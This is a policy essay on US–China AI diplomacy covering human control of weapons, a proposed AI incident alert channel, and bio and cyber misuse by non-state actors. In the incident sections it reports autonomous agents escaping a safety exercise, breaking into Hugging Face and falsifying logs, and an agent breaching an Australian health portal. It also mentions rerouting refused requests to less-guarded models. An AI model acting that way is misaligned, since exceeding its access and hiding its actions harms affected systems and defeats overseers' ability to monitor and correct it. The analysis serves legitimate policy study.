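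Verification matters less for a promise of human control than for a limit on weapons. If the United States keeps a person in charge and China secretly doesn't, an accident becomes more likely, but the American promise has not made the United States weaker. A president who wanted to keep a person in charge anyway loses nothing by promising to do so. The promise is therefore easy to make and keep, but it is also hard to argue that it changed what either government did.

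Declarations of human control have much of their effect inside the countries that make them. Armed forces draw on their leaders' public commitments when they write doctrine, train officers and tell contractors what to build. A contractor told to leave the decision to a person will design a different system from one told only to make the response fast. An American officer who thinks a plan automates too much can cite the president's words against it. Chinese officers can probably do the same with Xi's, since official writing in China tends to follow the leader's phrases closely.

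Domestic law could make a commitment firmer and easier for a rival to see. Frudd reports that in June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in the US armed forces and to protect human skills as AI spreads. Congress has not passed either. Such a law would give American courts, inspectors and legislators a reason to examine American systems, though it would not let China inspect them.

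There is little evidence that declarations have this effect on military AI, and it is hard to identify a system that either country changed because of the Lima declaration. A declaration may even do some harm if people hear that humans are in control and stop asking about early warning and targeting, where AI could shape the decision before any leader sees it.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments have found it much harder to agree on autonomous weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike, so the person who activates one may not know what it will hit, when, or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone is not autonomous if a remote pilot makes those choices, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

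Drones that pick their own targets offer a clear military advantage because they can keep fighting after the enemy jams their radio links, and a few people can launch large numbers of them. The slower side may lose a drone battle, whereas more time for thought makes everyone safer in a nuclear crisis. Governments are investing in these weapons. On September 30, 2026, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd.

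Diplomats have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 members and decides by consensus, so a single member can block a new rule. At its 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to prevent negotiations on a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). China was listed among 40 countries that wanted new law, but it supported a ban only on using the weapons, which would still let countries develop and stockpile them.

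The next review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi. In October, 163 countries had voted at the United Nations in favor of negotiating rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine abstained, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reported.

| | UN vote, October 2026 | CCW conference, November 2026 |
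|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Opposed binding rules; proposed five years of work on non-binding ones |
| Russia | Against | Opposed binding rules; blocked the agenda on the first day |
| China | Abstained | Open to a new protocol |

Russia did the most to obstruct the talks. It demanded that observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, speak only at the end of the session. No other country supported the demand, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but it halted the meeting before any discussion of weapons. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its conduct in Ukraine. According to Antena 3, diplomats told *The Guardian* that the Russians had acted in bad faith while the American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept.

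The Americans argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly as the technology changes. In a working paper quoted in the Bulgarian article *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, they also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians when armed forces use them properly. That is possible, since a weapon that aims better may kill fewer bystanders. But the Red Cross warns that the effects of these weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it difficult for a commander to know in advance whether an attack will be lawful.

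China's position is less clear. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted by The Straits Times, calls it a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China risks little by sounding open to a protocol while Russia and the United States are blocking one, so its real view will become clear only if they stop.

The conference ended in a compromise on November 21. A group of government experts has two years to draw up an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", but the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

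It has been hard to get the two main rivals to endorse even voluntary principles. A separate series of summits on the responsible military use of AI produces non-binding declarations. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, but the United States and China did not.

During the Geneva conference, the American delegation mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week, according to Antena 3, but it still resisted a binding treaty. The two positions can be reconciled because Bessent's narrower phrase requires only that a human be involved in launching a major military operation. A general could meet that requirement by personally ordering an offensive in which thousands of drones then chose their own targets.

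## Warning each other of serious AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other when an AI system goes wrong. A promise to keep people in charge of weapons is little help at that point. The channel is the most practical idea their official AI talks have produced, but the two governments have published very little about how it would work.

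### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The delegations were badly matched because each government sent people suited to the conversation it wanted. Technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, which also included officials from China's technology and planning agencies. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and complained about China's misuse of it, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's technology industry.

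No second round followed for more than two years. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons came from a meeting between the presidents, not from these talks. In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

The talks resumed in New York on September 20, 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads China's trade negotiations. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first US–China dialogue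 on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description overlooks the earlier talks in Geneva, unless the ministry meant the first dialogue within the trade talks, where the two countries now discuss AI.

Within a week, the two governments turned the proposal into a commitment at the Washington summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical announcements, which promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported, but the Chinese announcement calls it AI throughout. The White House promised the next session "by November 2026", while the Chinese announcement put it in November.

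A person close to the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the negotiators had run short of time and left the details for the November dialogue. According to the account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the two countries still had to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

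In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The AI result Bessent publicised afterwards was the understanding on military decisions.

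The dialogue session was a separate meeting. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed it for November 27. On November 24, a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still listed it as due that month. As of December 5, there seems to be no public record that the session took place or produced anything. Officials may have met privately, or they may have postponed the session. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

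The people in charge of the AI talks are now better matched in rank than those in Geneva were, and both can speak for their leaders. But neither is an AI specialist, and both are also responsible for a trade truce that runs only until January 10, 2027. If the truce fails, the AI talks may stop too.

### What a working channel needs

The two governments have to agree on when to use a telephone line and make sure that someone at each end knows what to do, which would be harder than setting up the line. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, as of mid-November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

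| | What the governments have to settle | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which events count as an AI incident | Examples, but no definition |
| Threshold | How serious an incident must be | "Serious", or a threat to national security |
| Staff | Who sends and receives warnings at any hour | Only that Bessent and He lead the talks |
| Time limit | How soon a warning is due, and when the clock starts | Bessent wants prompt warnings |
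| Confirmation | How the receiver checks that a message is real | Nothing |
| Companies | How facts get from a developer to its government | No procedure |

A serious AI incident is hard to define. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents fall into two broad kinds, accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A warning channel suits accidents better than attacks. When a company loses control of its own system, its government can learn what happened and has a reason to explain it. But if a criminal in a third country uses an open-weight Chinese model to attack an American bank, Beijing may know no more than Washington does, and the developer may not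 know its model is being used this way.

Analysts have suggested different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at a consultancy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan, at Brookings, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more warnings.

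A government could set its threshold by comparing the cost of a warning with the cost of silence. Let q be the chance that the rival will mistake the incident for an attack, L the cost of that mistake, r the share of the risk that a warning would remove, and C the cost of the warning in embarrassment and exposed secrets. The warning is worth sending if:

qrL > C

Suppose, for illustration, that mistaken retaliation would do a thousand times as much harm as sending a warning. If the rival would believe the warning completely, a 0.1% chance of mistaken retaliation is enough to justify sending it. If the warning would remove only a tenth of the risk, the chance has to be at least 1%.

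By this reasoning, the need for a warning depends less on the amount of damage than on whether the rival will notice the incident and wonder who caused it. An American AI agent that accidentally entered the control system of a Chinese power station would require a warning even if it had broken nothing, while a serious accident inside an American laboratory might not. Credibility also matters, because a government that expects its rival to ignore the warning has less reason to send it.

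The receiver also has to know that a message is real. Someone who wanted to provoke a crisis could send a false warning, and current AI makes it easy to imitate an official's voice. Written messages with agreed codes would help, as would a second way to check urgent messages, such as through an embassy. A channel for AI incidents would also need regular test messages, as the Cold War hotline had, and an agreed vocabulary in both languages.

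The largest practical problem is probably that companies hold most of the facts. Triolo told VOA that each government would need domestic rules requiring major developers to report serious incidents before the two could agree on when to notify each other. He also expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that federal cooperation might be slow and that California could start building a framework first. A state can require companies to report incidents to it, but Beijing would still need a contact in the federal government.

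### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking part in a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites.

Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the United Nations Security Council that it then used an open model from China. So Hugging Face evidently knew it was under attack while there was still something to defend. It may not have known who was responsible, and falsified logs would have made that harder to find out.

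VOA does not say when OpenAI realised that its agents had left the exercise it was running, or when it told the US government. Those two dates determine how early Washington could have warned anyone. If the time limit for a warning starts when a government learns of an incident, a company that waits a month to report one can delay the warning by a month without its government breaking the agreement.

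An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, but nobody told the Australian government until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Australia is a close ally of the United States, so China could hardly expect faster warning without a rule that binds AI companies.

Whether Washington owed Beijing a warning about Hugging Face depends on the threshold:

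- Under Triolo's trigger, it did, because agents had gained unauthorised access to an online platform in one of the two countries.
- Under Chan's, it probably did not, unless the break-in caused serious economic harm.
- Under Bessent's, it depends on whether someone in Washington considered the break-in a threat to national security.

There is a reasonable case for a warning even without proof of harm in China. Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face and Chinese engineers download them, so Beijing would have wanted to know whether the agents had altered any files. It might also have noticed unusual traffic and drawn its own conclusions.

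A useful first message could have briefly stated that agents from an American company had escaped a test, that the US government had not ordered the intrusion, which systems the agents had reached so far, and when the next update would come. Some of this might have been wrong because the logs were unreliable, so the agreement should let governments send provisional warnings and correct them later without penalty. Requiring governments to verify the facts first would encourage them to wait.

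Bessent argued afterwards that OpenAI's management was at fault, not "a swarm of agents", according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong report translated here. That is a sensible way to assign blame at home, but it wouldn't necessarily satisfy a foreign government, which might suspect an American company of acting for American intelligence.

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how one government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive infrastructure was not deliberate. A hostile government would offer the same reassurance, so a warning is more convincing when the receiver can test part of it. For example, the United States could tell China which internet addresses the agents were using and announce that the company running them would shut them down at noon. If the activity stopped at noon, China would have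 some evidence that the Americans understood the problem and wanted it to end. A hostile government could also stop on schedule, but only by giving up the attack.

### Incidents between military machines

Most discussion of the new channel concerns software made by companies. Horowitz and Scharre suggested rules that would serve a similar purpose for armed forces. Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would cover encounters between autonomous military vehicles, and is modelled on the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

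The main purpose would be to clarify the intention behind a machine's behaviour. When a destroyer steers towards another ship, its captain either meant to do so or made a mistake. When an autonomous boat does the same, it may be following an order, reacting to a situation its programmers never expected, malfunctioning, or being jammed by an enemy. There is no captain to radio, and the commander ashore may not know the cause either.

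An agreement could set a minimum distance between vehicles, define a signal that no one is aboard, and specify what a vehicle should do when another ship warns it away. It could also set procedures for returning lost vehicles and discussing incidents. Some of these issues arose in December 2016, when the Chinese navy took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines and returned it five days later, after protests from Washington.

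Rules of this kind would be fairly easy to check, but rivals can exploit predictable machines. If American drones always retreat when a Chinese ship comes within 500 metres, Chinese captains can clear an area by sailing towards them. Armed forces will therefore want to keep some of their machines' responses secret, especially those that involve firing back.

The agreement would also do little about agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. A drone has a location and often national markings, whereas an agent may operate through rented computers in several countries. Its owner may be the only one who can identify it quickly, so prompt warnings matter even more for agents than for drones.

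### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China already have several emergency hotlines, but these have a poor record. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that hotlines to China had rung for hours in empty rooms.

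The early 2023 balloon episode is a close comparison because it also involved an uncrewed machine and a claim that it had strayed by accident. A large Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on January 28. The Pentagon announced on February 2 that it was tracking the balloon over the northern United States. The next day, China said the balloon was a civilian weather airship and that wind had blown it off course. The American government called it a spy balloon, and a fighter jet shot it down off South Carolina on February 4.

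The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Fourteen months passed before Austin next held talks with a Chinese defence minister.

Communication failed twice. If the balloon really had drifted, China should have warned the United States before it reached Alaska. China explained publicly only six days after that, when Americans could already see the balloon from the ground and few people in Washington were inclined to believe the explanation. China then refused to talk when a call could have helped prevent further trouble.

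The equipment worked in the balloon episode, but Chinese officials may be unwilling to speak before the leadership has agreed on a position, and a call from an American minister requires an immediate answer. China has also used silence to show displeasure. In August 2022, it cancelled several sets of military talks, including those on safety at sea, because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Some Chinese analysts distrust crisis channels because they think the channels let American forces operate close to China with less fear of the consequences, much as a seat belt might encourage someone to drive faster.

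Military contacts have improved since then. American and Chinese officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026, and safety at sea in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because officials in the US administration disagree about it. These meetings are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis because they are taking place while the presidents are on good terms.

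### Whether a channel would help

AI warnings could avoid some of the problems that military calls have had. An alert can be a written message that needs only an acknowledgement, so nobody has to improvise an answer on behalf of Xi or Trump. Junior technical staff could have standing permission to send routine notices. The leaders would need to get involved quickly only in the most serious cases, such as an incident that affected nuclear command, as Sisson suggests.

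Even so, either government might withhold a warning because it would reveal a weakness. Reporting that an agent got past certain safeguards tells a rival that they can fail, and perhaps how. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Governments can manage the risk by limiting a warning to where the incident began, what it has affected and what the sender is doing about it. China would not need to know which flaw let the agents out in order to protect its own systems from them. OpenAI has publicly acknowledged that its agents broke into websites, so the United States would have given up little by telling China sooner. The concern is stronger for accidents in secret military programmes, and governments will probably stay silent about most of those.

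False alarms are harder to deal with. A high threshold for sending warnings reduces their number, but then staff get little practice and may not recognise a real emergency. A low threshold gives them practice, but they may stop reading carefully after many harmless notices. It would help to send minor incidents in a weekly list and reserve urgent alerts for anything the other side might mistake for an attack. A government could also abuse the channel by describing a deliberate attack as an accident to delay the response. The receiver can limit that danger by continuing to defend its systems regardless of any message it receives.

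The most serious doubt is whether anyone will use the channel when it matters. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by The Straits Times, thinks both countries could easily set it up but questions whether they will use it effectively. He also expects it to do little to slow competition between companies. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful, because the channel requires both governments only to recognise a shared vulnerability, not to trust each other first.

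Sun is right about what it takes to set up the channel, and the balloon episode suggests that Harjani is right to worry about its use. Agreeing to a channel commits a government to very little until one of its own AI systems fails. The government must then admit an embarrassing failure to a rival, perhaps within hours, without knowing whether the rival would do the same.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a different sequence to the Security Council in September. In Roytburg's account, governments would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and only then add a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alerts, which is easier and makes sense if incidents are already happening, since a warning can be useful without any way to verify other commitments. But it also means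 that neither side will have much reason to believe the first alerts.

The governments could test the channel before a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first emergency. A weekly test message and a joint exercise based on the Hugging Face break-in would take little effort and reveal no secrets. If China stopped answering the tests during a quarrel over Taiwan, or the United States stopped sending them during a quarrel over chips, each side would at least know not to rely on the channel.

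## Keeping dangerous AI capabilities from criminals and terrorists

Rival governments can discuss criminals and terrorists more easily than runaway AI systems, because neither government is responsible for these groups. A government that warns its rival about a runaway system has to admit its own failure. Scott Bessent has said the official US-China dialogue could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

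Many advocates of starting small would begin with keeping dangerous AI capabilities from criminals and terrorists. A terrorist's engineered virus could kill people in Beijing as easily as in Washington, and neither government would gain from the attack. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) bases its case for cooperation on a shared instinct for self-preservation. Each government can also do much of the work at home by making its own companies block dangerous requests, without showing its rival how the models work.

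### What American and Chinese experts propose

*AI risks from non-state actors*, published in February 2026, collects essays by four members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, two from the United States and two from China. In the opening essay, Kyle Chan argues that the two countries are well placed to act because their companies develop most of the leading models. He warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive system in either country.

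Suppose, to use invented figures, that American models refuse 99% of dangerous requests and Chinese models refuse 90%. An attacker who can use either will choose the Chinese models, where one request in ten succeeds. If American developers raised their figure to 99.9%, the attacker would be no worse off. Neither country can fully protect itself by improving only its own models, so each has a selfish reason to care how safe the other's are.

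This kind of arbitrage already happens. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, Anthropic found a platform that gave users in restricted regions access to Claude and rerouted their requests to models with looser safeguards when Claude refused them. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) notes that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, was less reliable than American models at refusing requests to make biological weapons. If that is typical of Chinese models, a common standard would demand more of Chinese developers than of American ones, and Beijing might see it as an unequal bargain.

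Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), a longer Chinese agenda, appeared seven months after the essays. The table lists what each author wants.

| | Measures | Condition or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chan (US) | Common guidelines on what models may answer; sharing information about people who try to misuse them; emergency contacts | Each country needs new offices to support the work |
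| O'Hanlon (US) | Chan's measures; vetting people who want advanced DNA-making tools | May fail while the great powers use technology against each other |
| Qi (China) | Parallel safeguards on chemical and biological answers; exchanges between regulators and researchers; unofficial talks about scenarios | Must not hold back economic development |
| Zheng (China) | Official talks on misuse; agreed red lines; work through the United Nations | Two countries are not enough |
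| Xiao (China) | Protected infrastructure; voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activity; compatible watermarks; action against fraud | No new sanctions just before talks |

The American and Chinese lists overlap a good deal, especially on chemical and biological safeguards. Michael O'Hanlon suspects that these measures will not be enough and adds that China and Taiwan should find a way to coexist, which would be a large step. Xiao calls misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising area for cooperation but thinks that child protection and AI's effects on jobs may be less politically sensitive. The two governments could probably agree on those two issues sooner, but such agreements would not prevent many attacks.

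Zheng Lefeng compares the problem with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. That effort worked partly because governments could control the critical materials, whereas AI is easy to copy and mostly in private hands. Zheng concludes that a deal between two countries has to expand to include more countries. But Lewis (2026) argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that each additional participant makes agreement harder, and that Russia, Europe and perhaps India will want to join.

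Lewis doubts that even two countries will manage it. The Cuban missile crisis frightened American and Soviet leaders into bargaining, and the rivals in AI have no comparable shared fear. China may also negotiate in order to slow the United States down. Both objections apply more to a pause in development than to safeguards on dangerous requests, which would slow neither country much. Chan isn't asking for a pause, and told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

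Acting at home is difficult. An American executive order of June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. By September the White House had not published its framework for the tests, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Chinese officials therefore can't compare it with their own rules. The White House had about 30 people working on biosecurity at the end of the Biden administration, but at times since then nobody there has worked on it full time, according to UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*.

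### Biological weapons

In August 2026, Samuel King and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI models trained on natural genomes had designed sixteen working viruses, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. These viruses infect only bacteria, and an attacker would still need laboratory skill, which chatbots may not teach well. Chatbots failed to help novices in a 2025 laboratory study, and SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the transcripts found that they had often given wrong advice, Homeland Security News Wire noted. This result is only mildly reassuring, because newer models are better at biology.

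Lewis thinks the danger is easy to exaggerate because biological weapons are hard to use and may infect the attacker. He goes too far in suggesting that almost nobody has ever used one. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and someone posted anthrax to American offices in 2001. The risk of infecting themselves probably deters most governments, but it would not deter a cult that wanted everyone to die.

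Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which users sought help with research that could support biological weapons. One user asked for a grant application for work on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Claude's safeguards blocked the request. Another user, a researcher, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks. Safeguards kept this researcher from using Anthropic's strongest models, and the company judged that the weaker ones gave only limited help.

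These are some of the best-documented cases, and they don't fit the argument about terrorists very well. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reports that Anthropic suspected the researchers in all five cases either had links to a government or military in a country it does not serve, or had deliberately hidden who and where they were. The countries it does not serve include China, Iran and Russia. Anthropic didn't name the countries involved. It also didn't accuse anyone of planning harm, since the same research can lead to a vaccine. But the chikungunya project had a link to a military research institute. If American officials shared a case like that with the wrong government, they might be warning the scientists' own employer.

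Screening DNA orders is a more promising way to cooperate. A company that makes DNA compares each sequence a customer orders with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, checks who the customer is, and refuses suspicious orders. This works whichever AI model advised the attacker. But it has to be widespread, because a terrorist turned away by an American supplier can try a Chinese one. The United States announced new rules on such orders in November 2026, and China could match them without revealing any secrets.

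AI also makes screening harder. Design tools can now produce molecules that never existed in nature, as the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* points out, and screening against a list of known threats may miss them. Experts in both countries would have to keep improving screening methods while being careful about what they told each other.

| | What governments could exchange | What would help an attacker |
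|---|---|---|
| DNA orders | Which companies must screen, and how they check customers | Altered sequences that get past the screening |
| Model safeguards | Kinds of request that every model should refuse, and how often it must succeed | Detailed test questions with correct answers, and prompts that defeat a safeguard |
| Warning signs | Hidden locations, relay services, banned users who return under new names | The laboratory methods a suspect was asking about |

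Chan proposes that the two countries share examples of prompts and outputs from attempted attacks. Sharing prompts that failed is sensible, but a prompt that worked is close to an instruction manual, and a rival's weapons programme could use it too. However, if American officials shared no examples and said only that a model had refused 99% of dangerous requests, their Chinese counterparts would have to take their word for it.

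Competition over AI can make each country more suspicious of the other's work in biology. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* argues that if the United States shuts China out of the most powerful models, Chinese leaders may think worse of American intentions in general, including on biological weapons. Regular contact between biosecurity officials would give those leaders better information than rumours, though it might not change their minds.

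### Trump's plan to verify the bioweapons ban with AI

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 23, 2025 that the United States would take the lead in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI to verify compliance in a way "that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the convention relies on declarations that nobody checks, and the United States had rejected a draft verification agreement in 2001. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the idea brilliant, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Trud. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the convention's members to spend less time analysing the details and use the political opening.

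The United States gave few details. It submitted no working paper on the plan to the convention's meetings that December, and instead held a lunchtime event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025). There, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said AI might help fill in declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains or improve the screening of DNA orders. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, whose author has attended these meetings for 29 years, DiNanno mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of the speech and did not connect it with AI. But CBW Events, which publishes reports from the talks, took DiNanno's attendance as a sign of political interest. The main meeting lasted only a day because Russia, which had praised Trump's idea in September, blocked the agenda.

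CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that by August 2026, American diplomats were questioning the words "legally-binding" in the draft text on verification. They also wanted to delete a sentence about the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that Chinese and American universities helped to write. An earlier draft had endorsed the guidelines. China was now willing to accept the word "acknowledge" instead, but nothing weaker.

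Members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text by the end of that session. Their last week of talks starts on December 7. Even if they finish, the text would only set up a group to discuss verification. The United States seems never to have published a design for Trump's system. AI could help compare a country's declarations with its published research, but it can't show what happens in a laboratory that inspectors aren't allowed to enter.

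### Cyberattacks

AI has changed who can carry out a serious cyberattack. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous attackers are now distinguished by how well they coordinate their AI tools rather than by technical skill. By September 2026, the company was warning that a single person could pose threats that would have been impossible a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*).

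China and the United States both have banks, hospitals and power grids to protect from criminals and terrorists, but both also employ hackers. The same AI model can find software flaws for engineers to repair or for an intelligence agency to exploit. Anthropic's September report also covered suspected Chinese, Russian and Iranian government-aligned users who had used Claude for cyberattacks. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that American officials restrict access to the strongest American models partly because they suspect that attackers in China could use them against critical infrastructure. Chinese leaders have similar fears about the United States.

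Suppose an American agency spots someone in China breaking into a company's network and considers telling Beijing. Let s be the chance that the intruder works for the Chinese state, B the benefit of Chinese help if the intruder is a criminal, and C the cost of showing a state hacker what the Americans have noticed. Telling Beijing is worthwhile if:

(1 − s)B > sC

If the harm would be four times the benefit, s has to be below 20%. It probably is for a gang that clones voices to defraud pensioners, but that is much less likely for an intruder who hides in a power company's network and steals nothing.

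Action against fraud is therefore the least contested of Xiao's cyber proposals. Chan notes that the two countries have worked together on cybercrime before, though only to a limited degree. Agreeing on protected infrastructure or lists of unacceptable activity would be much harder, because such agreements would be worth little unless they also bound state hackers. A promise not to attack power stations is close to arms control, and neither government could easily check that the other was keeping it. The 2015 accord on commercial hacking required much less. In 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had hidden in American energy and water networks, apparently to prepare for a conflict. China denied this.

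The suspicion extends to AI models. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. If each government thinks the other's models are spying on it, officials on both sides will be reluctant to run the other side's security tools or trust its warnings about flaws.

### Models that anyone can download

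A company can block requests and ban accounts only while a model runs on its own computers. Once it releases an open-weight model, it can't see who is using it, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing, often cheaply. Because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model may soon be available in a model that people can download and use without those safeguards.

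Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that American and Chinese interests in overseeing open-weight models are closer than they look. China's industrial strategy relies on these models, which also soften the effect of American chip controls. The American government has endorsed them too, as a source of innovation. A disaster caused by one open-weight model could turn the public in both countries against all of them. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a technical working group, which could later write common standards for the riskiest models.

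They also point out that anyone can inspect an open-weight model, so neither government has to trust the other's account of it. Both governments already test such models. CAISI has examined DeepSeek's, and a Chinese government-affiliated think tank has tested fifteen leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. Few areas of AI are so easy to check, but outsiders can inspect a model only after its release, when nobody can recall it. Catching a dangerous model before then would still require the developer's cooperation.

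The main objection is that safety rules could be used to shut out Chinese competition. MacCarthy reports that two US House committees are investigating Chinese models and that the State Department has told embassies to publicise their dangers. American AI companies would gain from a ban on Chinese models, since Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. MacCarthy compares the temptation to ban them with the tariffs that keep cheap Chinese electric cars out of the United States.

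MacCarthy proposes testing every model in the same way. A neutral body would write standards on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Authorised auditors would certify any model that met the standards, wherever it came from, and sites such as Hugging Face would have to check that foreign open models had passed before hosting them.

But the same rule can have unequal effects. If auditors tried to strip out each model's safeguards before testing it, many open-weight models would fail, many of them Chinese. Closed models would do better because outsiders can't retrain them as freely. Lewis recalls that in arms talks China used to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own, so Beijing would probably recognise the problem.

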